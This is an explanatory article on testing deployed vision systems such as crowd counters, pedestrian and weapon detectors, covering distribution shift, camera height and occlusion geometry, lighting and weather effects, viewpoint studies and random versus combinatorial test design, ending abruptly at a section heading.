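# Testing deployed vision systems under unfamiliar viewpoints, lighting and crowds

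## How camera position and crowding change what a vision system sees

A vision system is a computer program that reports what is in camera images, such as how many people are standing in a square, whether a pedestrian is crossing in front of a car, what a number plate reads, or whether someone is carrying a gun. Developers train the program on a large collection of labelled images from particular cameras in particular places. The buyer then connects it to a different camera over a different street, with different weather and crowds. Its accuracy there can fall well below the developer's own figures. The purpose of testing is to measure that drop, and find the conditions under which it occurs, before anyone relies on the system.

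A deployed system has four parts: a camera, a trained model that turns each picture into numbers, a threshold that determines which numbers trigger an alert, and a human operator who looks at the alert and decides what to do. The French trial of crowd-monitoring cameras in 2024 used this arrangement. The operator is a weaker safeguard than it suggests. In *AegisBench*, a test of person detectors for search-and-rescue drones, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) point out that an operator can notice a misplaced marker, but a picture in which the model missed everybody looks the same as one of empty ground.

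### Boxes, density maps and how to score them

A person detector draws a rectangular box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually evaluate detectors over a range of score thresholds, but as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes, users must choose one, such as 0.5, and discard every box that scores lower. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms.

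Drawing a box around each person works badly in a dense crowd, where bodies overlap, so most modern crowd counters produce a density map instead. This is an image-sized grid with an estimated number of people in each cell, and the cells add up to the crowd count. *Single Domain Generalization for Crowd Counting* (Peng and Chan, 2024) describes the usual training method. Annotators put a dot on every head in the training photographs, software spreads each dot into a small smooth blob whose values add up to one, and the network learns to reproduce the blobs from the photograph alone. A single cell may hold a few hundredths of a person. The method works in crowds because it never has to pick out an individual, but this also makes it hard to audit, because an operator who doubts a count of 412 has no list of 412 people to check. According to the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026),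 counters trained this way also suffer from "domain-locking", in which they stay tied to the blob size and the range of densities they trained on.

A small example illustrates the three measures that matter most here. Three photographs show 10, 20 and 50 people, 80 in total. A detector draws 12, 23 and 40 boxes on them, 75 in total, and 60 of those boxes correctly mark a person.

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Each box counts as an alert, so precision is 60/75, or 80%.
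- Recall is the share of real events that the system detects. Each person counts as an event, so recall is 60/80, or 75%. The other 20 people are misses.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the estimated count and the true count. The gaps are 2, 3 and 10, so the error is 15/3, or 5 people per photograph.

The detector missed 20 people and drew 15 boxes where there was no one, but these mistakes offset each other in the count, so its total of 75 is close to the true 80. Two-thirds of the error comes from the one crowded photograph, so the mean absolute error on a test set depends heavily on how many crowded pictures the set contains.

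### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which people use the system. If x stands for an image and y for the right answer (the true boxes, or the true count), then

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

That inequality covers two rather different kinds of trouble. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, separate them by treating the data as a mixture of conditions. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, let P₁ be the pictures that arrive by day, P₂ those that arrive by night, and so on. Then

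P_train = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …  and  P_use = r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + …

where the q's and r's are shares that add up to one.

Sometimes a deployment differs from the test set only in how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% by day and 40% by night. On a test set where nine-tenths of the people appear by day, its overall recall is 85%. On a street where half of them appear by night, it is 65%, even though recall in each condition is unchanged. A tester who reports day and night recall separately can foresee this drop.

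The harder case is a change in the images themselves, where the system meets a condition that was absent from its training data. One of the WILDS datasets contains photographs from wildlife cameras. Light, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation all vary from one camera to the next, and models trained on images from more than 200 of these cameras still did substantially worse on new ones. In practice the two cases overlap, since a training set may contain fog, but only in a handful of pictures.

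A detector's precision also depends on how often its target appears. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the standard term, prior probability shift, for a change in how common each label is. For example, a weapon detector with 80% recall and 24 false alarms a day would raise 8 correct alerts and 24 false ones in a test that stages ten weapons a day, a precision of 25%. At an entrance where a real weapon passes once in ten days, its precision would drop to about 0.3%, even if the model and the pictures of weapons stayed the same.

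*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) suggests that a buyer can only partly correct for a shift by moving the threshold. The paper tested a standard detector on a large set of driving photographs, using a threshold that held misses to 20% on clear days. At night, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought night-time misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driver or control room to work with.

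### What a camera shows of a crowd

Viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to what it films: height, distance, tilt and heading. Its effects follow from the pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which light passes through a single point onto a flat sensor. By similar triangles, a person of height H at distance d has an image height of

h = fH/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the person. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, worked this out for a car camera with a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian 1.8 m tall is 80 pixels high at 22.5 m and 30 pixels high at 60 m. For a car at 55 km/h those distances are 1.5 and 4 seconds away, and below 30 pixels even the human annotators had difficulty.

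Camera tilt changes a person's shape in the image as well as their size. A low, level camera films people from the side, while a steep one films the tops of their heads, without the head-above-shoulders shape a model may have learned. In *Crowd Counting by Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks with Side Information*, Kang, Dhar and Chan (2016) studied this by collecting 55 scenes filmed from heights of 2.2 to 16 m and at downward tilts of 10 to 65 degrees. They built a counter that takes camera height and tilt as extra inputs.

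Occlusion occurs when one person or object hides another from the camera. In the street video that Dollár and colleagues labelled, about 70% of pedestrians were partly or wholly hidden in at least one frame. Usually something blocked the view of them from the feet up, leaving the head visible. In a crowd, the head is often the only visible part of a person, and how much of it shows depends on the camera's height.

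The amount is easy to calculate. Put a level camera at height c, and a person of height H at distance d. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Perspective Information for Efficient Crowd Counting*, give the position of the top of that person's head in the image, which is f(c − H)/d below the horizon. For someone of equal height standing s metres directly behind, the same expression gives f(c − H)/(d + s), slightly higher up in the picture. The person in front hides everything below the first of these lines. What remains visible of the person behind is the gap between the two:

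f(c − H)/d − f(c − H)/(d + s) = f(c − H)s / [d(d + s)].

At distance d + s, one metre of real height takes up f/(d + s) pixels. Dividing by that turns the gap back into metres:

visible strip = s(c − H)/d.

Suppose people 1.7 m tall (H) stand 0.5 m apart (s) in both directions, 15 m from the camera (d). The crowd density is then about 4 people per square metre. With the camera 3 m above the ground, the visible strip of a person standing behind another is 0.5 × 1.3/15, or about 4 cm, which is mostly hair. With the camera at a height of 8 m, the strip is 0.5 × 6.3/15, or about 21 cm, which is nearly a whole head. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the two strips are about 3 and 14 pixels high.

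Four people per square metre is ordinary at a busy event. G. Keith Still's crowd-safety page *Static crowd density (general)* gives British guidance limits of 2 for events in general, 4 for moving queues and 4.7 for standing viewers at sports grounds. According to WA Health's *Events Guidelines* (2022), walking speed at 4 people per square metre is below 0.5 m per second, a third of the normal pace, and at densities above 6, people often lose control and fall. The low camera therefore loses sight of heads at densities where a crowd manager most needs a count.

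The strip equals the spacing s multiplied by the steepness of the view, (c − H)/d. A few more values, all for people 15 m away, show how this affects testing.

| Camera height | 1 person per square metre | 4 people per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 42 cm | 21 cm |
| 3 m | 9 cm | 4 cm |

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector needs 6 cm of a person's head to be visible. A tester starts with the high camera and the sparse crowd, then packs the crowd, and the detector passes with 21 cm visible. The tester goes back to the sparse crowd and lowers the camera, and the detector passes again with 9 cm visible. Neither result shows that the detector will fail with the low camera and the packed crowd. Because viewpoint and density interact, only a test that combines them can reveal this failure.

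People in real crowds can be more visible than the formula predicts. They stand off to one side of each other, and a person 10 cm taller than the one in front shows 10 cm more, which matters more than the geometry in the 3 m view. Visibility falls with distance, and at 30 m the 8 m camera sees a strip of only about 10 cm. The formula best describes a well-aligned crowd on flat ground.

Mounting a camera higher can reduce how much people hide one another, but it also makes them smaller in the image. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008) reports on video of extremely dense crowds of pilgrims at Mina, in Saudi Arabia, filmed from a pole 35 m high. The view was almost straight down, and people mostly did not hide one another. But the image covered only 28 by 23 m, at 25 pixels per metre, which leaves about 5 pixels for a head. For some tasks, the loss of detail matters at much lower heights.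 *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a simulated search over camera heights from 1.5 to 7.5 m at a road junction. Detection was best, at 90.6%, from the lowest height with the camera pointing steeply down, and it got worse above 5 m. That system looks for individual cyclists and pedestrians, where occlusion is a smaller problem than in a packed square, so its best height does not indicate how high to mount a camera for counting crowds.

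Measurements on synthetic crowds support the geometry. In *Enhancing and Dissecting Crowd Counting by Synthetic Data*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2022) rendered 24,000 pictures with up to about 1,000 computer-generated pedestrians at random positions, from cameras pointing 30, 50, 70 or 90 degrees downward. A counter trained and tested at 30 degrees had a mean absolute error of 20 people, while one trained only on straight-down views had an error of 180 on the same 30-degree pictures. But the counter trained at 30 degrees did better at 50 degrees, an angle absent from its training, with an error of 16.5. The researchers attribute this to occlusion, which is worse at the shallower angle. An unfamiliar view can therefore be easier than a familiar one, and error may rise after a camera move because the new view contains less information rather than because the model lacked training for it.

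In the same experiments, training on pictures with fewer than 200 people and testing on those with more than 400 gave an error of 155, while the reverse gave 28. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model learns to cope with occlusion from dense pictures but not from sparse ones. They tabulate camera angle and crowd size separately, however, so their results don't show what happens when both change at once. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) notes that counting systems commonly report too few people when some are partly out of sight. A person watching the same screen may overestimate instead because, according to Still's page, a crowd can look denser from a low camera.

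### Light, rain and texture

The positions of the camera, the person and anything between them determine which parts of the person appear in the image. Light and weather affect whether those parts still show the cues, such as edges, contrast and surface patterns, that the model learned to use to recognise people.

In low light, fewer photons reach the camera, so random noise makes up a larger share of the signal. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened drone photographs to 4.5% of their original light, about the exposure of a dim dusk, and kept each detector's threshold at its setting for clear daylight. Recall fell to exactly zero for three detectors of different designs on two datasets. In a check on 300 real night photographs, 2 of 759 people were detected. Extra training on milder darkness raised recall somewhat on the artificially darkened photographs but not on the real ones. *How Reliable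 Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that vehicle detection in road scenes is also less stable at night than in fog or rain.

Glare, by contrast, drives pixels to their maximum value and erases the detail there. Rain is harder to characterize because the word covers several conditions. The detectors that failed at dusk lost at most 11% of their recall under simulated rain on one of the two datasets, which added streaks to a slightly dark and blurry picture. But in a small experiment with real rain on a car's camera, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports that pedestrian detection fell from 100% to 8.3%. A jet of air across the lens raised it to 41.6%, so water on the glass caused a good part of the loss, which a test with streaks alone would have missed.

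Overall contrast does not predict how much smoke or dust harms detection. In *AegisBench*, artificial smoke and dust lowered contrast almost equally, but one detector had a recall of 39% in smoke and 6% in dust. The difference must come from the loss of something more specific than contrast.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested the long-held suspicion that image models rely on texture, the fine repeating detail of a surface, where people rely on shape, which would make unusual clothing or paving a serious problem for the models. They removed one cue at a time from photographs of everyday objects. An older network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Humans kept 76% in the shuffled condition, and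 the best of the newer networks they highlight kept 65%. These networks classified single objects, so the figures do not carry over to street cameras, but they do suggest that losing the outline of a head and shoulder, as happens in a packed crowd, could hurt a model more than an odd fabric would.

Low cameras, dense crowds, dusk and wet lenses can all occur together, and nobody can photograph every combination. Domain randomisation draws the properties of synthetic scenes (light, texture, camera, objects) at random, for training or testing. Test coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that has been tested. With three camera heights, three crowd densities and three light levels, a tester who starts from ordinary settings and changes one thing at a time tries every condition but only 7 of the 27 combinations.

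## Controlled photographs and rendered scenes

Changing one factor at a time is the most direct way to learn why a system fails, but it leaves most combinations untested. A tester takes two pictures that differ only in one factor, such as camera height, and runs the same model on both. If the model is right on one and wrong on the other, that factor caused the difference, at least for that object, lighting and background. The average change in accuracy over many such pairs measures the factor's effect.

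Pairs like these do not show how often the factor occurs in use. In the notation used above for distribution shift, controlled images give the accuracy under each condition P₁, P₂ and so on, but the shares r₁, r₂ have to come from a survey of the deployed cameras.

### ObjectNet

Researchers have long used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Such collections draw on pictures that people chose to share online, so chairs tend to stand upright, in the usual rooms, facing the camera. A classifier can score well by relying on these patterns. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid them by paying people to photograph household objects according to instructions.

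Contributors recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk each picked an object they owned from a short list. A phone app described the object in a few words but showed no picture, to avoid steering people towards a typical example. It then showed a box with labelled faces turning from the object's usual position to the requested one. The contributor took the object to the assigned room, lined it up with the box on the screen and photographed it. The app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 object rotations.

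Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers discarded about half. Many contributors who did not have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The remaining 50,000 photographs show 313 kinds of object, with about 160 pictures of each. Four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, so the photographs of a typical object cover at most 27% of them.

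Barbu and colleagues then tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that appear in both collections. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same kinds of object. ResNet-152, a widely used network, named 29% of the objects correctly with its first guess. In a preliminary check, seven people scored around 95%. The newer classifiers did better than the older ones on both collections, but the gap in accuracy between the collections hardly changed.

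Part of the drop had more to do with how the objects were framed than with odd angles. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, and *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that the original test had run classifiers on scenes with several objects. When *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cropped each photograph to the target object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. Cropping removes the surroundings and makes the object fill more of the frame, so either could explain the gain. Both matter for a street camera, where a person usually occupies a small part of a busy picture.

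Barbu and colleagues also tried to divide the loss among the factors they had varied. For each kind of object, they ranked the settings from best to worst, then averaged across objects. The best and worst rooms were about 15 points apart, as were the best and worst camera angles, and the gap for rotations was 20 points. Ranking exaggerates these gaps because some room will always come out best by chance. With 160 photographs per object, each room has about 40, so a classifier that was right 30% of the time in every room would still show an average gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms. The gap due to chance is probably somewhat smaller here, since accuracy ranged from under 5% for plates to more than 60% for plungers, and chance produces smaller gaps when accuracy is very low or very high. The breakdown by factor is still much weaker evidence than the overall drop.

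A small amount of retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs of each object raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 photographs of each raised it to 50%. On eleven other collections, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points. This suggests that a handful of pictures may not be enough to adapt a model to a new site, although images from a single fixed camera vary much less than photographs taken in 6,000 people's homes.

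Later models have closed most of the gap. By 2025 the best general-purpose image models classified about 80% of ObjectNet images correctly, compared with 88% or 89% of ImageNet images. ObjectNet still reveals differences between models that score almost the same on ImageNet. Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 score 87.3% and 88.4% on ImageNet, but 66.4% and 79.0% on ObjectNet. A buyer who compared them on ImageNet alone would have had little reason to prefer DINOv3, even though it is far more accurate with unfamiliar angles and rooms.

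These scores don't carry over directly to surveillance or driving, because the objects are all indoors, mostly centred in the picture and rarely hidden behind anything. ObjectNet also excludes people as a category, for privacy.

### Rendered objects and edited backgrounds

Real photographs never vary one condition while holding everything else fixed. ObjectNet's contributors could match the requested pose only to within about 20 degrees, and some held the object in their hands while others propped it up. A renderer is software that computes a picture from a three-dimensional model of the object, a camera position, a light source and a background. The tester can change one of these and leave the others exactly as they were. The tester also knows the right answer without labeling the picture, having put the object there.

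*Objaverse* (2022), which introduces a collection of labelled 3D models, includes an experiment of this type. The researchers rendered each object in 12 random orientations on a plain background of ImageNet's average colour. They then tested several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. The share of all pictures that a version labelled correctly was far lower than the share of objects that it labelled correctly in at least one of the 12 orientations. Only the orientation differed between pictures of the same object, so it must have changed the answers.

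The second measure is lenient, though. A model that recognises every bag from exactly three of the 12 directions would score 25% on the first measure, 100% on the second, and 0% if a bag counted only when the model recognised it from all 12. A fixed camera captures whichever side of a bag happens to face it, so if people carry their bags at random angles, the first measure is closer to what the camera's owner will get.

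A plain background makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes context the model may rely on. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested this by editing pictures of oddly posed objects. Replacing the natural background with grey made most models worse but improved the strongest. In another experiment, the researchers kept the object upright and rotated only the background. The weaker models lost some accuracy, while the strongest were unaffected. Because the effect of a background can differ between models, testers have to measure it again for each new model.

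The texture experiments by Burgert and colleagues, described above, illustrate a difficulty with editing photographs. Smoothing a picture to remove texture also softens fine outlines, so an edit meant to remove one cue may weaken another. Rendering has a similar problem. When a tester turns a chair by 60 degrees, only the angle changes in the software, but the picture now shows different legs, a different outline and perhaps no seat. If accuracy drops, the reason could be that the model was trained on few images of chairs from that side, or that a chair is hard for anyone to recognise from there.

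### Views from which models fail

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, separated these two explanations. They studied nine foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers build into their own systems. Such a model turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and a smaller program added on top uses the features to name the object or describe the scene. Ideally the features of a sofa would change little as the camera moves a few degrees around it. The researchers measured how far this holds with an instability score. For a view v with features f(v),

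instability(v) = the average distance between f(v) and f(u), over all views u close to v.

A view counted as unstable if its score fell in roughly the top 3% for that model. One set of test images consisted of renderings of 8,200 household products, with a picture every 5 degrees around each. The other came from real videos of about 19,000 everyday objects.

The unstable views formed two groups. In the first, which the researchers call accidental views, the camera lines up with the object so that its shape disappears, as when a painting seen exactly from the side becomes a thin line. In the second, the shape is visible but the angle was probably rare in the model's training data, as with an upright mattress seen from the front. A captioning model built on CLIP described one such mattress as a computer, and a dresser seen from an accidental viewpoint as a book.

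Accuracy fell in both groups, but much further on the rendered products. There, CLIP's five best guesses included the right category for 69% of stable views, 43% of rare views and 3% of accidental ones. On the real videos, its first guess was right for 79% of stable views, 68% of rare views and 48% of accidental ones. The videos have natural backgrounds, which may help a model guess what a thin line is, and the model has fewer categories to choose from. When the researchers instead trained a small classifier on each model's features, all nine classifiers still did worse on accidental views than on stable ones. The loss on rare views varied much more. On the real videos, the classifier using features from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, lost less than one point on rare views, while another lost more than 21.

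The rare views also differed from model to model. The researchers measured agreement between two models as the number of views that both put in a group, divided by the number that either did. Average agreement was 0.52 for accidental views and only 0.12 for rare views. (It was 0.99 for stable views, but that means little when nearly all views count as stable.) Accidental views follow from the shape of the object and the position of the camera, so a tester can list them in advance for any model. Rare views depend on what each model was trained on, so a list of bad angles compiled for one supplier's system will miss most of those for another's.

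A vision system would be more useful if it could warn its operator when the camera angle was bad. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable views from the features alone. It was right 82% to 97% of the time on rendered products, depending on the model, and 72% to 77% of the time on real video. This result is surprising, but an alarm built on the classifier would have low precision if unstable views were rare, just as a weapon detector does at a quiet entrance. If 3% of views are unstable, and the classifier is right about 75% of both the stable and the unstable ones, about 92% of its warnings will be false.

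Lilova, Bibo and colleagues tested how far a camera can move around an object before a model loses track of it. Their study, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), covers seven foundation models and uses real pictures of 15 kinds of object, including sofas, sinks and toy dragons, grouped by camera angle in steps of 15 degrees from 0 to 90. The models have to segment each object, which means marking the pixels that belong to it.

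The method involves no training, so the results depend on the features themselves. The researchers cut the reference pictures into small patches and stored each patch's features with the correct label. To segment a picture from a new angle, the program compares each patch of the picture with the stored ones, finds the 30 most similar and combines their labels. The score is the area where the predicted and true shapes overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the 15 kinds of object and the background. A perfect answer scores 1. The four difficulty levels differ in how many angles the reference pictures cover.

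| Level | Angles stored | Angles tested | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | DINO | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 15°, 45°, 75° | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0°, 45°, 90° | 15°, 30°, 60°, 75° | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Hard | 0°, 90° | 15° to 75° | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Extreme | 0° only | 15° to 90° | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

DINOv3 lost less than 5% of its score between the easiest and the hardest level, while TIPS lost 31%. The ranking of the models also changes between levels. The original DINO, from 2021, beat its successor DINOv2 when the program had stored views from several angles, but fell behind when it had only one. Someone who compared the two only on familiar angles would therefore pick DINO, which performs worse after a large camera move.

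To find each model's breaking point, the researchers also divided its score at every angle by its score at 0 degrees. They defined the breaking point as the first angle where this ratio fell by 0.1 or more from the previous step. Only TIPS broke, at 30 degrees, with a fall of 0.115. C-RADIOv2 passed, with a largest fall of 0.097. This definition misses gradual decline. A model that lost 0.09 at each of the six steps would end up with less than half of its original score and never break, and testing it every 5 degrees instead of every 15 would make it look even safer. A limit on the total loss would be more useful to someone installing a camera, such as the widest angle at which the model keeps 90% of its score.

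These pictures are also less controlled than renderings, because the background and shading change as a real camera moves around an object. A fixed grid of angles can miss a narrow range where a model fails, which is one reason researchers have built programs such as ViewFool to search for viewpoints that cause failures.

### Moving a robot's camera

When a system acts on what it sees, a mistake on one picture changes where it goes and what it sees next, unlike in the experiments so far. *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Sun, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measures how displacing the camera affects such a robot. The robot moves through a simulated building, following written instructions such as walking down a hallway and passing a cabinet on the left. At each step, a program called ETPNav processes pictures taken in 12 directions, proposes nearby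 places to move to, adds them to a map and picks one. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of its goal.

ETPNav was trained with its camera at one height and angle. For each run, the researchers moved the camera up or down by a random amount of up to 0.5 m and tilted it by up to 30 degrees. In buildings not used in training, the success rate fell from 57% to 47%. On a second set of tasks, with longer routes and instructions, it fell from 54% to 39%.

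They also tested particular camera positions, including those of two commercial robots, the LoCoBot and the Stretch RE-1. The last column of the table below shows results after their extra training method, which teaches the program to produce similar features for the same scene from different camera positions.

| Camera position | Success, original program | Success, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
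| Standard | 57% | 58% |
| Random height and tilt | 47% | 55% |
| About 0.45 m lower, no tilt | 52% | 57% |
| 0.5 m lower, tilted +30° | 36% | 50% |
| 0.5 m higher, tilted −30° | 47% | 52% |
| LoCoBot | 54% | 56% |
| Stretch RE-1 | 23% | 44% |

The original program lost about 5 points when the camera was lowered without being tilted, and about 20 points when it was lowered by nearly the same amount and tilted. Most of the larger loss therefore came from the tilt or from the combination of tilt and lower height. A test of tilt alone would show which, but the table doesn't include one.

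The most important result for a buyer is the original program's 23% success rate on the Stretch RE-1. Averaged over random camera positions, the program succeeds in 47% of runs, which might be tolerable, but a Stretch owner gets the lower rate because the robot's camera is always in the same place. Across the 81 fixed positions that Sun and colleagues tested, the success rate had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. An average over random positions is a fair forecast for a company with a large, mixed fleet of robots, but a poor one for any single installation, including a fixed street camera.

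The extra training reduced the standard deviation to 3.7 points and raised the Stretch's success rate to 44%, without harming results at the standard position. Simply continuing to train the program on pictures from random camera positions raised its average under random positions by 3 points, compared with 8 for the full method.

Finally, the researchers tried both versions of the program on a real robot in an office and a lounge, with 25 runs in each. The original succeeded in 7 runs in the office and 5 in the lounge, and the retrained version in 11 and 12. The extra training therefore seems to help outside the simulator, although the gain in the office was only four runs. The real camera stood 0.7 m above the floor, slightly below the lowest position used in that training. There were no runs with the camera at its standard height, so it is unclear how much harm the low camera did. The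 real tests also differed from the simulated ones in layout, light and sensors, any of which could explain why the original program did so much worse than the 52% it achieved in simulation with a camera at 0.8 m.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Controlled variation can also test whether a system answers consistently when nothing important has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the large language models behind chatbots, many of which accept pictures as well as text. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

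The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If one success in a family was enough, they scored 100%. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%, and the five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score still reflects how often the system contradicts itself on a question that a person would get right every time, which a user would notice.

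Which of these scores matters depends on the camera's job. A weapon that stays in view for several seconds appears in many frames, and a detector needs to spot it in only one of them to alert the operator. However, every extra frame is also another chance for a false alarm, so a detector that needs only one positive frame will produce more false alerts than one that waits for several. Consistency matters more for a crowd count used to decide whether to close a gate, because a single bad reading can have consequences.

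Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. Extra reasoning time helped the models much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which also suggests that perception is a weak point. If a model has misread a picture, any further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

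Scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy ones would be. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) uses tasks chosen to require looking back and forth across a picture, such as counting the loops in a tangle. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, or 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. No model solved any of the five tangled-loop problems. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a set of 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that are easy for people, after its developers had removed ambiguous questions and checked the answers.

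People find all of these pictures easy, but the best models score about 97% on one set and 10.6% on another. To estimate a model's error rate at a station entrance, a tester needs a representative sample of pictures from that entrance. Neither score gives that rate, because most frames there may be simpler than a tangle of loops and a few may be harder.

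## Random sampling and deliberate search for failures

Testers can get a representative sample of conditions by drawing them at random. This is easy with a renderer, which can give each image its own camera height, crowd density and lighting. The results give a precise estimate of how often the system fails, but they can miss rare failures. Some researchers therefore use worst-case search, in which an optimiser looks for conditions that make the system fail.

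### What a random test can establish

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the images that a scene generator can produce. A single random image avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent images all avoid it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a test without failures. The limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore

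p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 images without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

| Random images | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Upper limit on p if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 99.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 0.03% |

The formula assumes independent draws, but video frames are not independent. Two minutes of video at 25 frames per second contain 3,000 frames, but they show mostly the same people in the same light, so they may provide only as much information as a few independent images.

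Both results also hold only for the distribution that the test samples from. If a condition is 100 times as common at a site as in the generator's images, failures tied to that condition will also be 100 times as common there. Even if the test shows that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the rate at the site could still be 10%.

### Five factors with ten levels each

If an image generator varies camera height, camera tilt, crowd density, light and weather, with ten levels of each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A test of 10,000 random images covers about 9.5% of them rather than 10%, because some combinations come up more than once.

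Suppose the system always fails when a low camera films a packed crowd at dusk, and is right the rest of the time. This combination of three levels makes up one image in 1,000, so it appears about ten times in the test and lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A buyer would probably be pleased with 99.9% accuracy, but the error rate would be 10% on a festival night if the combination made up a tenth of the images.

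The ten failures are even easier to overlook if the system also makes ordinary mistakes. If its error rate elsewhere is 5%, its score would vary by about 0.2 points between random tests of this size, twice the loss the tester needs to notice.

A partial remedy is to measure coverage over smaller combinations. Any two of the five factors have 100 combinations of levels, and there are ten pairs of factors, so a pairwise test must cover 1,000 pairs of levels. Each image covers ten of these, and a well-planned test needs only 100 to 121 images. In the 121-image test, the levels are numbered 0 to 10, with one spare, and there is one image for each choice of a and b from 0 to 10. In that image, factor i has the level given by the remainder when a + bi is divided by 11. The levels of any two factors determine a and b, so each pair of levels appears exactly once. Any real level can then replace the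 spare one. Adding a term ci², with c also running from 0 to 10, covers every combination of levels for any three factors in 1,331 images.

In the earlier example with three camera heights, three crowd densities and three light levels, nine well-chosen pictures cover every pair of settings from different factors. One of them shows the packed crowd from the low camera, a combination that the tester who changed one thing at a time missed in seven pictures.

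A pairwise test set has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a particular combination of three levels, while the 10,000 random images miss, on average, fewer than one of the 10,000 three-factor combinations. The random images therefore have a coverage of 9.5% or nearly 100%, depending on whether the tester counts combinations of five factors or three.

Covering a combination doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a failure there. Ten errors in ten images would stand out if the tester broke the results down by combination. But if the system failed on only about five of those images, and its ordinary error rate was 5%, chance alone would probably produce at least one other combination with as many errors.

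### Four ways to miss a failure

A large randomised test can miss a failure for four reasons:

1. The combination is too rare in the sample. A failure that needs one particular level of all five factors has a 90% chance of staying out of 10,000 random images.
2. The factor is absent from the generator. A program that simulates rain as streaks in the air will never put water on the lens, however many images it produces.
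3. The test draws the failure, but the average or the metric hides it. This happens in the festival example, and also in a crowd count where missed people and false boxes cancel out.
4. The fault lies outside the image. Someone may mount the camera behind a tree, the video link may drop out, or the model may have no output category for what is in front of it.

Drawing more random images helps only to find rare combinations of conditions. Worst-case search also finds these, often more efficiently, but it uses the same generator and metric as the random test, so it can't discover a factor that nobody programmed into the generator, or a broken video link.

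### Random poses of a school bus

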